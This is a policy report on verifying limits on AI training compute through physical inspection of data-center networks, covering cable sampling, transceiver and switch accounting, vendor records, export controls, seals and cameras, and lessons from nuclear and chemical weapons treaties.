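Six inspectors could finish in three eight-hour days. If they read every cable correctly, they would be certain to find a ring that joined all 16 pods. They would have about a 95% chance of finding a ring of eight pods with three cables per pair, and 86% with one. The chance of finding a swap that joined only two pods would be about one in three. According to a guide to sampling for plant inspectors, distributed by NAPPO (the North American Plant Protection Organization), sampling can never prove that a pest is absent, only that the level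 of infestation is probably below some limit. Likewise, finding no violation here would be good evidence against a large violation but weak evidence against a small one.

The same plan would take about 210 inspector-hours in the hall with 128 pods, assuming that searching the building took eight times as long. The hall would have eight times as many accelerators, but the work would grow by only about half. Detecting a ring of 16 pods in that hall would take far more work, because the 1,983 scattered traces alone would need about 330 inspector-hours.

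For comparison, the IAEA may spend up to 50 person-days a year on routine inspections of a nuclear reactor, where a person-day is up to eight hours of access for one inspector. Two visits a year to the 16-pod cluster would take about 35 person-days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes physical inspection as possible now but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Published estimates suggest that the labor of inspecting chips is affordable. Baker's rough calculation puts the direct cost of inspecting AI data centers at or below what countries already accept for nuclear inspections. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* estimates that an organization about the size of the IAEA could monitor training runs of 10^25 operations or more. Neither estimate includes tracing cables, so the hours above would be additional.

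## What can vendor shipment records reveal?

Vendors keep their own records of how many transceivers an operator has acquired. Inspectors need that total to learn about parts that aren't installed, because an operator with a thousand extra transceivers in a warehouse across town could still pass every cable trace in the data hall.

Nuclear inspectors have done this kind of bookkeeping for decades. They start with a counted stock, add what arrives, subtract what leaves, and count again. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* writes the calculation as

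MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the stock counted at the beginning, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out (including scrap), and PE is the stock counted at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be on site. MUF is the unaccounted difference. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, calls the same quantity the inventory difference.

With uranium powder, a small difference between the recorded and measured amounts is normal because scales are imprecise and some powder sticks to the pipes. Transceivers, however, can be counted one by one. According to the Department of Energy, the difference for countable items should be zero, and any other result needs investigating, though the cause may only be an accounting mistake. A data center would probably have many such mistakes at first, since technicians have had little reason to record every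 failed module they throw away.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* lists three kinds of report: an initial report of what a country has, inventory change reports, and material balance reports that close each period. The country under inspection supplies all three. Vendor records would give data-center inspectors a delivery figure that does not come from the operator.

### A year of transceivers

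The 2,048-accelerator cluster from the earlier example has 8,192 transceivers in its ports. Operators seldom publish how many spares they keep, so this example assumes 164 at the start of the year, or 2% of the number installed. The deliveries, returns and closing count below are also invented.

| | Transceivers |
|---|---|
| Counted at the start (8,192 in ports, 164 spare) | 8,356 |
| Delivered during the year, from vendors' records | + 300 |
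| Returned to vendors, with paperwork | − 20 |
| Should be on site | 8,636 |
| Counted at the end (8,192 in ports, 180 spare) | 8,372 |
| Unaccounted difference | 264 |

Inspectors who counted only the ports would have found 444 units missing. Of those, 180 were in the storeroom, and some of the other 264 may have failed.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057% of the links between network cards and leaf switches in Alibaba's production clusters fail each month. At that rate, about 28 of this cluster's 4,096 links would fail in a year. Technicians who replaced the modules at both ends each time would use 56 modules. The operator returned 20, so staff could have thrown away the other 36 without paperwork. This estimate is generous, because a link can fail when its modules are fine. *SHIFT* (2025) reports that network cards caused 9.1% of all training failures at Alibaba,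 and optics 6.7%.

This leaves 228 transceivers, enough for 114 fiber links. Joining all 16 pods in a ring takes 48 links, so the missing modules could supply more than twice what a cheater needs. In a separate fat-tree, at four transceivers per accelerator, the same modules would connect only 57 accelerators. A shortage can therefore be too small to matter for a hidden cluster but still large enough to join the declared pods.

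The result depends heavily on the failure rate. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have its first failure within half an hour. At that rate, the smaller cluster would have about 820 link failures a year, almost 30 times as many as at Alibaba's rate. The five-year figure is an assumption for illustration. The operator in this example started with 164 spares, received 300 more and ended with 180, so it used at most 284, which rules out 820 failures unless most repairs needed no new module. An operator who bought 900 modules and claimed 820 failures would be harder to contradict.

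An agreement could avoid most of this argument by requiring operators to keep every failed module until inspectors have counted it. Even 820 modules would fit in a few boxes. A cheater might buy dead modules elsewhere to make up the count, so inspectors should also check serial numbers against the vendors' lists, although a cheater could fake serial numbers too.

### Who makes the parts?

The market research firm Cignal AI (2026) counted more than 42 million transceiver modules of 400 Gb/s or faster shipped in 2025, split between 400 and 800 Gb/s. Almost 20 million more shipped in the first quarter of 2026, most of them 800 Gb/s, and Cignal AI expects shipments of 1.6 Tb/s modules to pass 10 million in 2026. Another research firm, TrendForce, projects that total transceiver shipments will rise from 26.5 million in 2023 to over 92 million in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *Global AI Optical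 Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026*.

The 384 undeclared links in the earlier Llama example would need 768 modules, and at the first-quarter rate manufacturers ship that many about every five minutes. Industry totals are therefore useless for finding a hidden network. Inspectors would need records of individual shipments that list the buyer, the model and preferably the serial numbers.

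The Chinese company Innolight leads the market for data-center optics. Cignal AI estimated its 2025 revenue from them at more than $5 billion, roughly a quarter of the market total, ahead of Eoptolink (also Chinese) and Coherent (American). Innolight has grown quickly since then, and its total revenue was about $4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Zhongji InnoLight revenue and profit more than double in 3Q26* (2026). Chinese companies supply nearly two thirds of the world's optical transceivers and make up seven of the top ten suppliers, according to estimates from two research firms collected in Stanciuc's *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (2026).

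A few large vendors could thus cover much of the market, but the number inspectors would need to deal with is rising. Shortages have pushed cloud builders from the usual two or three module suppliers to between five and seven, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX*. Fewer companies supply the newest modules. *直击光博会* (李, 2026), a report from an optics fair in Shenzhen, quotes a manufacturer as saying that mainly the leading firms can deliver 1.6 Tb/s modules at scale. An exhibitor there described Broadcom and Marvell as strong in the signal-processing chips inside fast modules. Those chips might be easier to track than the modules, but some newer designs reduce or omit the chip.

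Few companies design high-capacity switch chips. Outside China, the main ones are Broadcom, NVIDIA, Marvell and Cisco, and all four use the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Broadcom is the largest seller of Ethernet switch chips to other equipment makers, while NVIDIA dominates InfiniBand. The market for finished switches is less concentrated. Arista builds its switches mainly around Broadcom's chips, NVIDIA and Cisco use their own chips, and contract manufacturers such as Celestica and Accton build switches for cloud companies. In China, Huawei designs both chips and switches.

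### Which part is easiest to track?

High-capacity switches are probably the best choice, with their chips as a second check. The table assumes one main chip per switch, which is usual for a 64-port model, though some larger switches have several.

| Part | Number in the cluster | Leading suppliers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch chips | 96 | Broadcom, NVIDIA, Marvell, Cisco | Out of sight inside the switch |
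| Switches | 96 | NVIDIA, Arista, Cisco, contract manufacturers | Owners can resell them |
| Transceivers | 8,192 | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent | Small, numerous and often replaced |
| Fiber cables | 4,096 | Many | Anyone can make one from bulk fiber |

Inspectors can count all 96 switches in a morning, so they don't need to sample. Switches also rarely fail. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* gives Alibaba figures showing that 0.051% of leaf switches have a critical error or crash each month. For 96 switches, that is about one every 20 months, and a restart may fix some of those. An operator may have a good explanation for a few dozen missing transceivers, but needs to show inspectors where the switches went if two go missing in a year.

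Inspectors could check shipment records at several points in the supply chain. TSMC has records of how many switch chips it delivered to Broadcom, Broadcom has records of which switch makers bought them, and the switch makers have records of who bought the switches. A cheater would have to falsify or remove one of these records to hide a switch. The chip also sets the switch's maximum bandwidth, so inspectors could use a record of the chip model to calculate how much traffic a missing switch could carry.

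Any such system has to set a minimum switch capacity, since nobody could track every office switch. Suppose the agreement covers switches of 25.6 Tb/s or more, the capacity of 64 ports at 400 Gb/s. A cheater could instead use eight older switches, each with 32 ports at 100 Gb/s, to get the same total capacity. Compressed training would need only an ordinary office switch, and rewiring the pods in a ring would need no extra switch. Switch records are therefore useful against a large, fast, hidden network but nearly useless against these two methods.

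### What could a mismatch mean?

The mix of missing parts is more informative than the total. A two-layer fat-tree has about 85 transceivers per switch. Twelve missing switches and about 1,000 missing transceivers would match what a 256-accelerator cluster needs, which suggests an undeclared hall. Inspectors should then check whether any accelerators are also missing and whether another of the operator's buildings uses more electricity than expected.

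If transceivers and cables were missing but no switches were, that would suggest a stockpile for rewiring. Inspectors would then count the parts in all the operator's storerooms at the same time. Alternatively, the missing parts may already be in use on links that the port map leaves out.

Sometimes a vendor's records and an operator's declaration will agree on the number of modules but not on the model. For example, a vendor may have shipped 300 modules of 800 Gb/s to an operator who declared 300 of 400 Gb/s. Inspectors could then use the vendor's record to choose which modules to test, and avoid the difficulty of proving that an unknown module is slow.

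Inspectors may also find more parts than the records predict. A surplus matters even if every part is in its declared place. If an unreported supplier delivered the extra parts, it may also have delivered others that inspectors have not found, which makes the balance doubtful for every site it could have supplied.

Many differences between vendor and operator records will have ordinary explanations. Vendors record a module when it leaves the factory and operators record it when it reaches the hall, so a module in transit on the day of the count will appear to be missing. A company may also have moved parts between its own sites. The agreement would need a common cutoff date and a record of transfers, or inspectors would spend much of their time checking delivery notes to explain these differences.

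### Where the records fall short

Ordinary cloud networks use the same switches and transceivers, so a company can take parts from a site that no one inspects. Inspectors would therefore have to account for parts across the whole company, where small errors add up. If a cloud company owned a million transceivers and could account for 99.9% of them, the missing 1,000 would exceed the 768 in the Llama example.

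A vendor also knows more about its first customer than about the equipment's current owner. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped a server with banned Nvidia chips to Malaysia, but the server was found in Shanghai (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). Leasing creates a similar problem, because control of the equipment can change while the equipment stays where it is. A CBS News investigation found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced AI chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in NVIDIA's own checks against smuggling (Dent, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, 2026).

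These cases involve accelerators, which are expensive and export-controlled. Sellers have had much less reason to track transceivers, and a reseller of unbranded modules may not know which factory made them.

Records that begin with the agreement would also miss everything bought before it. By Cignal AI's counts, manufacturers shipped about 62 million fast modules in the 15 months to March 2026. An initial inventory would include only the modules that operators chose to show. Inspectors could ask vendors for old invoices, which would at least identify the large buyers but wouldn't show where modules went after a buyer resold them.

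The Chinese government could press Innolight and Huawei to leave a delivery out of their shipment records, and the US government could do the same with NVIDIA and Broadcom. The records are therefore most credible when the vendor and the data center are in rival countries. For example, the US government would find it hard to alter Innolight's records of sales to American operators, because Innolight is a Chinese company. Vendor records provide no such check on a Chinese data center that uses Huawei switches and Innolight modules.

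US policy could remove some of this accidental benefit. Stanciuc reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has drafted a ban on importing new models of Chinese transceivers, to prevent data theft and malware. In November 2026 the agency was still considering the ban and Microsoft was lobbying against it, according to *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* (Tom's Hardware). If American operators switched to American suppliers, Chinese inspectors would have to rely on records from companies under US jurisdiction.

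### Do US export checks cover network equipment?

The closest existing system is the US effort to keep AI chips out of China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licenses and sometimes sends officers to check whether equipment is where the buyer said it would be, as it did in the Supermicro case. According to EconoTimes, the department has also said it will require licenses for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for US-headquartered companies.

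BIS has too few resources to check everything. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar attributes BIS's difficulties as of July 2026 largely to a small budget and outdated technology, and recommends reserving site visits for high-risk exports. Video tours are cheaper but easier to fake. Another option is to estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server, but this reveals little while the chip is in transit or in a warehouse. It wouldn't work for a fiber cable or an ordinary transceiver, which can't respond. Avellar suggests that independent auditors could do some of the work, though the government has no system for accrediting them. Avellar also suggests that methods developed for export controls could later serve an international AI agreement.

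Congress is considering a more systematic approach, the Chip Security Act. According to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), the bill would require exporters to use security mechanisms that may include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. A draft from the House Rules Committee mentions periodic "audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. The bill would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each covered product's location and user, according to PRIA, a service that summarizes legislation. Such a record would be close to the register that an inspector of network equipment would want.

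Industry and a lawmaker disagree about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

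The inspections themselves may be weak. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Audits are also only one of about four options, and Commerce would choose which to require. In mid-November, negotiators were still discussing whether to include the bill in the annual defense act. Huizenga had proposed in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that the government first assess which mechanisms would work.

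None of this would track network equipment sold separately. The bill's definition of covered products, in the text published by the House Select Committee on China, includes chips in two export categories for advanced processors, and computers. A complete GB300 rack would probably count as a computer, along with the network cards and scale-up switches inside it, but a leaf switch or a box of transceivers would not.

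The 2022 US export controls on AI chips applied only to chips whose links could carry at least 600 GB/s in total, so NVIDIA made a version of its A100 with slower links for China. The government dropped the link-speed test a year later. An older entry on the control list, 4A003.g, covers some equipment for combining computers over links faster than 2 GB/s, but it exempts passive parts and network controllers, and it does not create a register of where the equipment is.

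Congress could add high-capacity switches and their chips to the bill's list of covered products. But the bill applies to products in foreign countries, so even then it would create no record of a switch that an American company made and sold to an American data center. An agreement that covered American data centers would need a separate rule for domestic sales.

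## What keeps the network unchanged between visits?

An inspection shows how the network was wired on one day. In the 16-pod cluster, a technician could change the wiring in about an hour by moving 48 plugs, so inspectors need a way to prevent such changes after they leave, or at least to detect them.

### How long would it take to rejoin the pods?

If the fibers are already in place, rejoining the pods is routine. *Minimal Rewiring* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google enlarges a network while it is running. Technicians move short cables at patch panels placed close together, and one expansion typically involves thousands of links. In one realistic example, they would move 6,063 of 28,056 links in two stages. Pods with their own backend switches are always this easy to rejoin, because connecting them in a ring takes no new parts.

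An agreement can make rejoining slower by banning the backend network, which leaves each server as a pod of its own. The time to rejoin the pods then depends on what the operator did with the 96 switches, 4,096 cables and 8,192 transceivers. If the operator left everything installed and only unplugged one end of each cable, plugging them back in at the same pace as before would take about 85 hours of labor, or a little over four hours for a crew of 20.

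Suppose instead that the parts are in a storeroom. If each switch takes two hours of labor to mount, each transceiver half a minute to insert, and each cable ten minutes to run and plug in, the job takes about 940 hours, or six working days for the same crew. The old fibers are quite likely to still be in the cable trays, in which case the job would take less than three days. Mogul and Wilkes, two Google engineers, write in *Physical Deployability Matters* (2023) that Google seldom removes old cables when it adds new ones, because technicians might damage or remove the wrong thing. An agreement should therefore require operators to take out the fibers as well as the switches.

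These labor times are guesses, but published build times suggest they are about right. Mogul and Wilkes estimate that five extra minutes on each of 10,000 items would add about a week to a project, which implies a crew of roughly 20. NVIDIA says that training at Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 accelerators, began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Tom's Hardware's *First in-depth look at Elon Musk's 100,000 GPU AI cluster* reports that, according to NVIDIA's chief executive, installing the accelerators took three weeks. Colossus is about 50 times the size of the example cluster, so a company in a hurry could probably rebuild the smaller network in days, though crews may have laid some of the fiber at Colossus before the first rack arrived. The whole project, including the building, took 122 days.

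An operator that has to buy everything will spend most of the time waiting for delivery. According to the network operator RETN, typical waits for optical networking equipment have grown from about three months to between 12 and 15, and some orders take 18 months or longer (EconoTimes, *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%*, 2026). These figures may not apply to data-center modules, but other reports also describe shortages. *Networking demand remains resilient, but component shortages threaten shipment schedules* (Jing, 2026) attributes longer waits for networking equipment to a lack of memory, circuit boards and other components. *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (James, 2026) reports that the laser maker Lumentum was supplying about 30% less than its customers needed.

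A government or a large customer might be able to get its order filled ahead of others, since the world produces 8,192 modules in less than an hour. An operator with several data centers might be able to take the parts from another site instead of ordering them.

The table shows how long a forbidden network could run between two visits if the operator knows the dates and needs as long to remove the network as to install it.

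| What the operator starts with | Time to connect | Days of use between monthly visits | Days of use between visits six months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pods with their own backend switches | 1 hour | Almost 30 | Almost 182 |
| Backend installed but unplugged | Half a day | 29 | 181 |
| Backend parts in a storeroom | 1 week | 16 | 168 |
| Nothing, with a three-month wait for parts | 14 weeks | 0 | 77 |
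| Nothing, with a twelve-month wait for parts | Over a year | 0 | 0 |

A cheater would lose little by interrupting training for a visit, because training software regularly saves its progress and can resume later. Visits on known dates are therefore almost useless against an operator who only has to plug cables back in afterward.

Inspections work better on random dates. If visits came at random about once a month, inspectors would have an 83% chance of arriving at least once during 54 days of training, the period for which Meta reported interruptions to its Llama run. With two random visits a year, the chance would be about one in four. Seals and cameras make up for infrequent visits because inspectors can use them to discover a violation that has already ended.

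### Seals, blockers and cameras

A tamper-evident seal is a loop or sticker that doesn't stop anyone from opening a door but is hard to remove and replace without leaving a trace. The inspector closes the door of a patch panel or switch cabinet, seals the latch, photographs the seal and writes down its number. At the next visit, the seal should be intact and match the photograph.

After inspectors have traced the whole network once, seals could spare them from tracing it again at each visit. In the 16-pod cluster, the operator could put each pod's six switches in a locked cabinet, and inspectors would seal the 16 cabinets. They would also seal the 64 server racks, because someone could join pods by moving cables at the server end. Checking 80 seals at two minutes each would take less than three hours, while tracing every cable again would take two people five weeks.

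Repairs are the main difficulty. At the rate Meta reported, a cluster of this size would have about one unexpected interruption a day. A restart fixes many of them, but technicians would still open the racks often, and a seal broken every few days would be worthless as evidence. Inspectors could instead seal a guard over each server's network plugs, so that a technician could replace a power supply without breaking the seal. At Alibaba's failure rate, this cluster would have only two or three failed links a month. When a network part failed, the technician would log the repair, work in view of a camera and fit a new seal from a numbered batch. Inspectors would later trace the cables behind every replaced seal.

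A number alone is weak protection, as the Supermicro case suggests, where someone allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. The IAEA's traditional metal seals have random marks inside, which the agency photographs before use and checks against the photographs when inspectors bring the seal back. The agency also uses an electronic seal that sends light around a loop of fiber and records the time of every opening. This seal would suit a data center because inspectors could compare the openings with the repair log.

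Port blockers are inserts that lock into empty sockets and come out only with a special tool. Anyone can buy the tool for a common model, so a blocker mainly prevents honest mistakes unless it also has a numbered seal. If an agreement allowed a GB300 rack only one uplink, the rack would need 107 blockers for its backend, frontend and storage cages, and more for its unused Ethernet ports. Blockers are especially useful on switches with built-in optics, where a cheater needs only a fiber to use an empty port.

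Cameras are better at catching large deliveries than small changes. A colleague of Mogul and Wilkes described large data centers as "active construction sites," so an hour of replugging on video could look like any other repair. Inspectors would have to search the footage for work that the repair log doesn't explain. The loading doors have less activity to check, and a delivery of 96 switches is easy to see. But a transceiver fits in a pocket, so inspectors can't control the supply of transceivers with door cameras. The cameras also need sealed housings, backup power and digitally signed images, or the operator could substitute old footage.

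The network can provide another alarm. Zhao and colleagues describe a Google monitor that alerts staff when someone disconnects a link in use. A similar monitor would send inspectors 48 alerts if a cheater joined the pods in a ring, because the cheater would have to disconnect 48 cables in use. Some patch panels also monitor their own connections, though Mogul and Wilkes warn that they cost more than ordinary panels and may have software bugs. Inspectors couldn't rely on either device alone if the operator controlled its software. However, operators have their own reasons to want such monitoring. Mogul and Wilkes recommend tamper-resistant equipment and continuous auditing, partly because a malicious employee could add an undeclared network card.

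### Spare parts and short notice

Under joint custody, the operator and the inspectors each put a lock on the spare-parts storeroom, so neither side can get in alone, and they record everything that goes in or out. This could lengthen the time needed to rebuild a backend from a week to several months.

Technicians would still need some spares nearby. At Alibaba's failure rate, the cluster uses about five transceivers a month, so ten on the data-hall floor would cover normal repairs and could supply only five undeclared links. All spare switches should stay in custody, because a single extra switch could join all 16 pods. Custody doesn't help against a cheater who moves cables already in use, or one who keeps parts in another building that only vendors' records would reveal.

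Short-notice visits work if the notice is shorter than the time needed to hide the violation. Dismantling a complete backend takes days, so the 24 hours' notice the IAEA gives could be enough in a hall where no backend is allowed. In a hall with separate pods, a violation could be hidden much faster, so the agreement would have to let inspectors in within minutes of arriving, or require all staff to leave the hall as soon as the inspectors reach the gate.

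### Connections that need no new cable

Even without advance notice of an inspection, an operator with optical circuit switches could separate the pods while inspectors were signing in at reception. *TopoOpt* (2022) compares these switches with robotic patch panels, in which software directs a machine to rearrange the fibers. The panels take several minutes, and the switches are about ten thousand times faster. The whole rewiring job speeds up by much less, because operators also move traffic off the links beforehand and test them afterward. Poutievski et al. (2022) found that Google's rewiring jobs were 9.6 times faster at the median with optical switches than with manual panels, and about three times faster on average.

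The simplest safeguard is to unplug and seal any fiber that could join two pods, so that the mirrors in the optical switches have nothing to connect. Mogul and Wilkes report that when Google changed the layout of its networks, moving the fibers at each rack of optical switches took several hours of labor. An operator could also replace the optical switches with ordinary patch panels. *Mission Apollo* (2022) explains that Google moved away from manual panels because rewiring and retesting them became unmanageable at its scale, but an operator with permanently separate pods has much less need to rewire. Inspectors should check every patch panel for a power cable, because a powered panel may be robotic.

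The management network is harder to disconnect because technicians need it for repairs, and it already reaches every server. Each pod could have its own management switch with one uplink. Inspectors would supply a speed limiter for the uplink, then seal the switch's unused ports. At 1 Mb/s, a 1 GB software update would take more than two hours, so operators would sometimes need permission to use a faster setting, as they would for loading models.

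Scher and Thiergart suggest a metal cage around each pod to block radio links, which need no cable. Pipes and power cables would pass through specially fitted openings, and inspectors could test the cage by putting a transmitter inside and listening for its signal outside. They would have to repeat the test after any building work, because a small gap or a badly fitting door can let a signal out. Cages around equipment that uses this much power and cooling could be expensive, but they would give inspectors a single door per pod to seal and film.

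### What the nuclear precedents suggest

The IAEA relies heavily on seals and cameras to monitor facilities between visits. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. That averages a little over two per facility, so the devices have to cover most of the year. Baker found no known major failure of the agency's system in its strongest form, which includes wider access to undeclared sites.

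The worst gaps in monitoring came when governments cut off access. In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear site, then expelled the inspectors. Other governments knew immediately, but seals and cameras could not stop the country from restarting its reactor, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iran stopped giving the agency its camera recordings in February 2021 and removed 27 cameras in June 2022. The IAEA said afterward that it had lost track of how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran had produced.

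An AI agreement could reduce this risk by requiring cameras to send their recordings out of the building every day and by treating a lost signal as grounds for an immediate visit. After a gap in the recordings, inspectors could retrace the network, but they could not tell from the cables whether the operator had trained a model during the gap.

Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Resident inspectors were the main safeguard at the missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty Americans lived beside the plant for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States, based on its own intelligence, accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and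 the treaty collapsed in 2019.

Watching a gate works well for objects as large as missiles. At a data center, it would work for racks and switches but not for transceivers. Resident inspectors could also check seals at any hour without notice. But keeping thirty people at one factory for thirteen years took 390 person-years, so permanent teams would make sense only at the largest data centers.

Inspections under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, relied on surprise. The United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors announced a visit at least 32 hours before landing in the host country but named the base only after they arrived, and the host then had one hour to restrict movement there. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. The visits never resumed, Russia suspended its participation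 in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

The treaty's restriction on movement is the part most worth copying, though a data center would need a deadline much shorter than an hour. When the treaty's visits stopped, satellites could still photograph missile silos, but they can't see cables inside a building. A data-center agreement therefore needs seals and cameras even if it allows frequent surprise visits.

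Andersson Sundén and colleagues also recommend continuous monitoring, with inspections as a backstop. They studied 99 verification provisions in 33 treaties and found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other. These figures show which methods governments accepted but don't measure how well the methods worked. The monitoring they propose for AI includes electricity use, chip exports and patterns in cloud use, none of which would reveal that someone had moved a few cables.

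Their proposal for automatic triggers is more useful here. They note that governments tend not to demand a formal inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. If a broken seal or a failed camera automatically led to a visit, no government would have to make an accusation.

### What if a country leaves the agreement?

Seals and surprise visits are meant to expose secret cheating, but a government that openly leaves the agreement can cut the seals and send the inspectors home. Scher and Thiergart cite the US withdrawal from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as an example of such a policy change. They say that simply unplugging cables "would work" to limit bandwidth but may not be a good long-term solution.

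Other countries would have some warning, because a frontier training run takes weeks or months. Restoring unplugged cables would add only hours to that warning, and reinstalling a stored backend network would add about a week. If the operator had destroyed the parts or sent them abroad, replacing them might take a year at RETN's delivery times, though a government could shorten that delay by seizing equipment from ordinary cloud data centers.

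The Iran deal included both reversible and irreversible limits. Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into monitored storage, from which it could retrieve them, and permanently disabled the core of its Arak reactor by filling it with concrete. About a year after the US withdrew from the deal, Iran was enriching uranium beyond the agreed limits. The reactor had still not started up when Israel bombed it in 2025.

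Scher and Thiergart reply that few safeguards would survive years of open defiance. Even limits built into chips would fail if a country learned to make its own chips. They also see it as an advantage that governments could lift the limits if large training runs became safe. A government may also be more willing to accept a restriction it can undo.

The objection is still a good reason not to rely on cabling alone to delay a country that leaves. Destroying the backend switches would lengthen the delay for ordinary training, but would do much less against compressed training, which the country could run with office switches and basic Ethernet cable.

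## What would an inspection expose or disrupt?

Governments are more likely to let inspectors in, and to stay in the agreement, if inspections reveal few secrets and break nothing. Cable inspections reveal fairly few secrets, because inspectors never need to see the data on the network. Breakage is the bigger worry, because optical connectors get dirty easily and inspectors would want hundreds of them unplugged.

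### What would inspectors learn?

Inspectors with a port map and a parts count would know how many accelerators the operator has, how it connects them, and which companies supplied the switches and modules. Empty ports would show how much room the operator has left to grow. The size of a pod is also a clue to the size of the largest model it serves, because the pod has to hold a complete copy of that model.

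The map would also be useful to a saboteur. In the single network of 2,048 accelerators, a failed spine switch disables one of each leaf's 32 upward cables, while a failed leaf cuts 32 accelerators off from the backend. A saboteur with the map would know to attack the leaves and could also find the management switches that reach every server. A hacker could use the list of models to look for equipment with known software flaws.

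Model weights, code and users' requests would stay hidden, because they exist only as data and a technician disconnects each fiber before the inspectors shine their light through it. Small leaks are possible, for example if a device name on the port map includes the name of a customer or a secret project. A more serious risk is the laptop that inspectors plug into a switch to test whether the map is live, since it could bring in malware or copy data. The two sides could buy a new laptop together for this test and leave it at the site afterward.

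Methods that record traffic put more sensitive information at risk. The taps that Cankaya describes would log only message headers and hashes (short codes calculated from the contents, which change if the contents change), and the operator would keep the messages. But a tap has to read the original data to calculate the hash. On the frontend network, that data includes users' prompts and the model's answers, and on the storage network it includes model weights as they load. Cankaya counts leaks of weights, data and usage patterns among the main threats, and suggests that operators copy and check everything a tap sends out. Inspectors would also see the wiring, because they would still have to look for cables that bypass the taps.

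*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem as a tradeoff between transparency and security. To show that it is complying, a country has to reveal information that an adversary may be able to exploit. The tradeoff is worse when the information is sensitive or when inspectors learn things unrelated to the agreement. Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces against him. There is no tradeoff if other governments' intelligence agencies already know everything an inspection would reveal.

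Some companies have already published much of what a cable inspector would see. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks of OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters, including the models of the network cards and switches and a remaining weak point. It doesn't give locations, spare parts or port maps. Inspecting a commercial data center like these would mainly add exact numbers and full port maps to what rivals can already read.

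Military data centers are a harder case because armed forces that see AI chips as crucial to their power won't want a rival to know where all the chips are. Harack and colleagues, who raise this concern, recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would also let inspectors visit a data center without seeing a military base.

Operators could reduce the exposure further by keeping the map in the building. Each day, an operator could add a secret random number to the map file and send only a hash of the file to the inspectors' "mailbox". The random number would stop anyone from working out the map by guessing. Inspectors would read the full map on site and check that the file produces the hash they received that morning.

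### Managed access in a data hall

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for protecting secrets during an inspection. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member country. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets the host protect anything unrelated to chemical weapons, an approach called managed access. The host may cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a banned substance is present. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to address the inspectors' concern another way, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting them look into a room from the doorway.

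The table adapts these measures and the Chemical Weapons Convention's general inspection rules to a data hall. No treaty contains the rules in the right-hand column.

| Chemical weapons inspections | Possible rule for a data hall |
|---|---|
| The host may cover sensitive equipment | Covers may hide screens and customers' names, but never a socket or a cable |
| The host may log off computers | The operator locks every screen except the one with the port map |
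| Inspectors bring approved equipment, and the host may check it on arrival | Both sides approve the models of light source, module reader and camera in advance |
| Inspectors choose the items to inspect | Inspectors draw racks and cables at random, and the operator can't refuse one |
| Inspectors ask the host's staff to operate equipment | A technician unplugs, cleans and reconnects each cable while inspectors watch |
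| The host takes the photographs that inspectors request, and each side keeps a copy | The operator's staff use a camera with no wireless connection, and both sides check each picture |
| The host may limit chemical analysis to presence or absence | Inspectors report only pass or fail for each cable |

Letting the operator's technician handle the cables protects the operator from spying and sabotage, but a dishonest technician could unplug the wrong cable. Inspectors should put their own numbered tag on the chosen cable first and hold the light source themselves.

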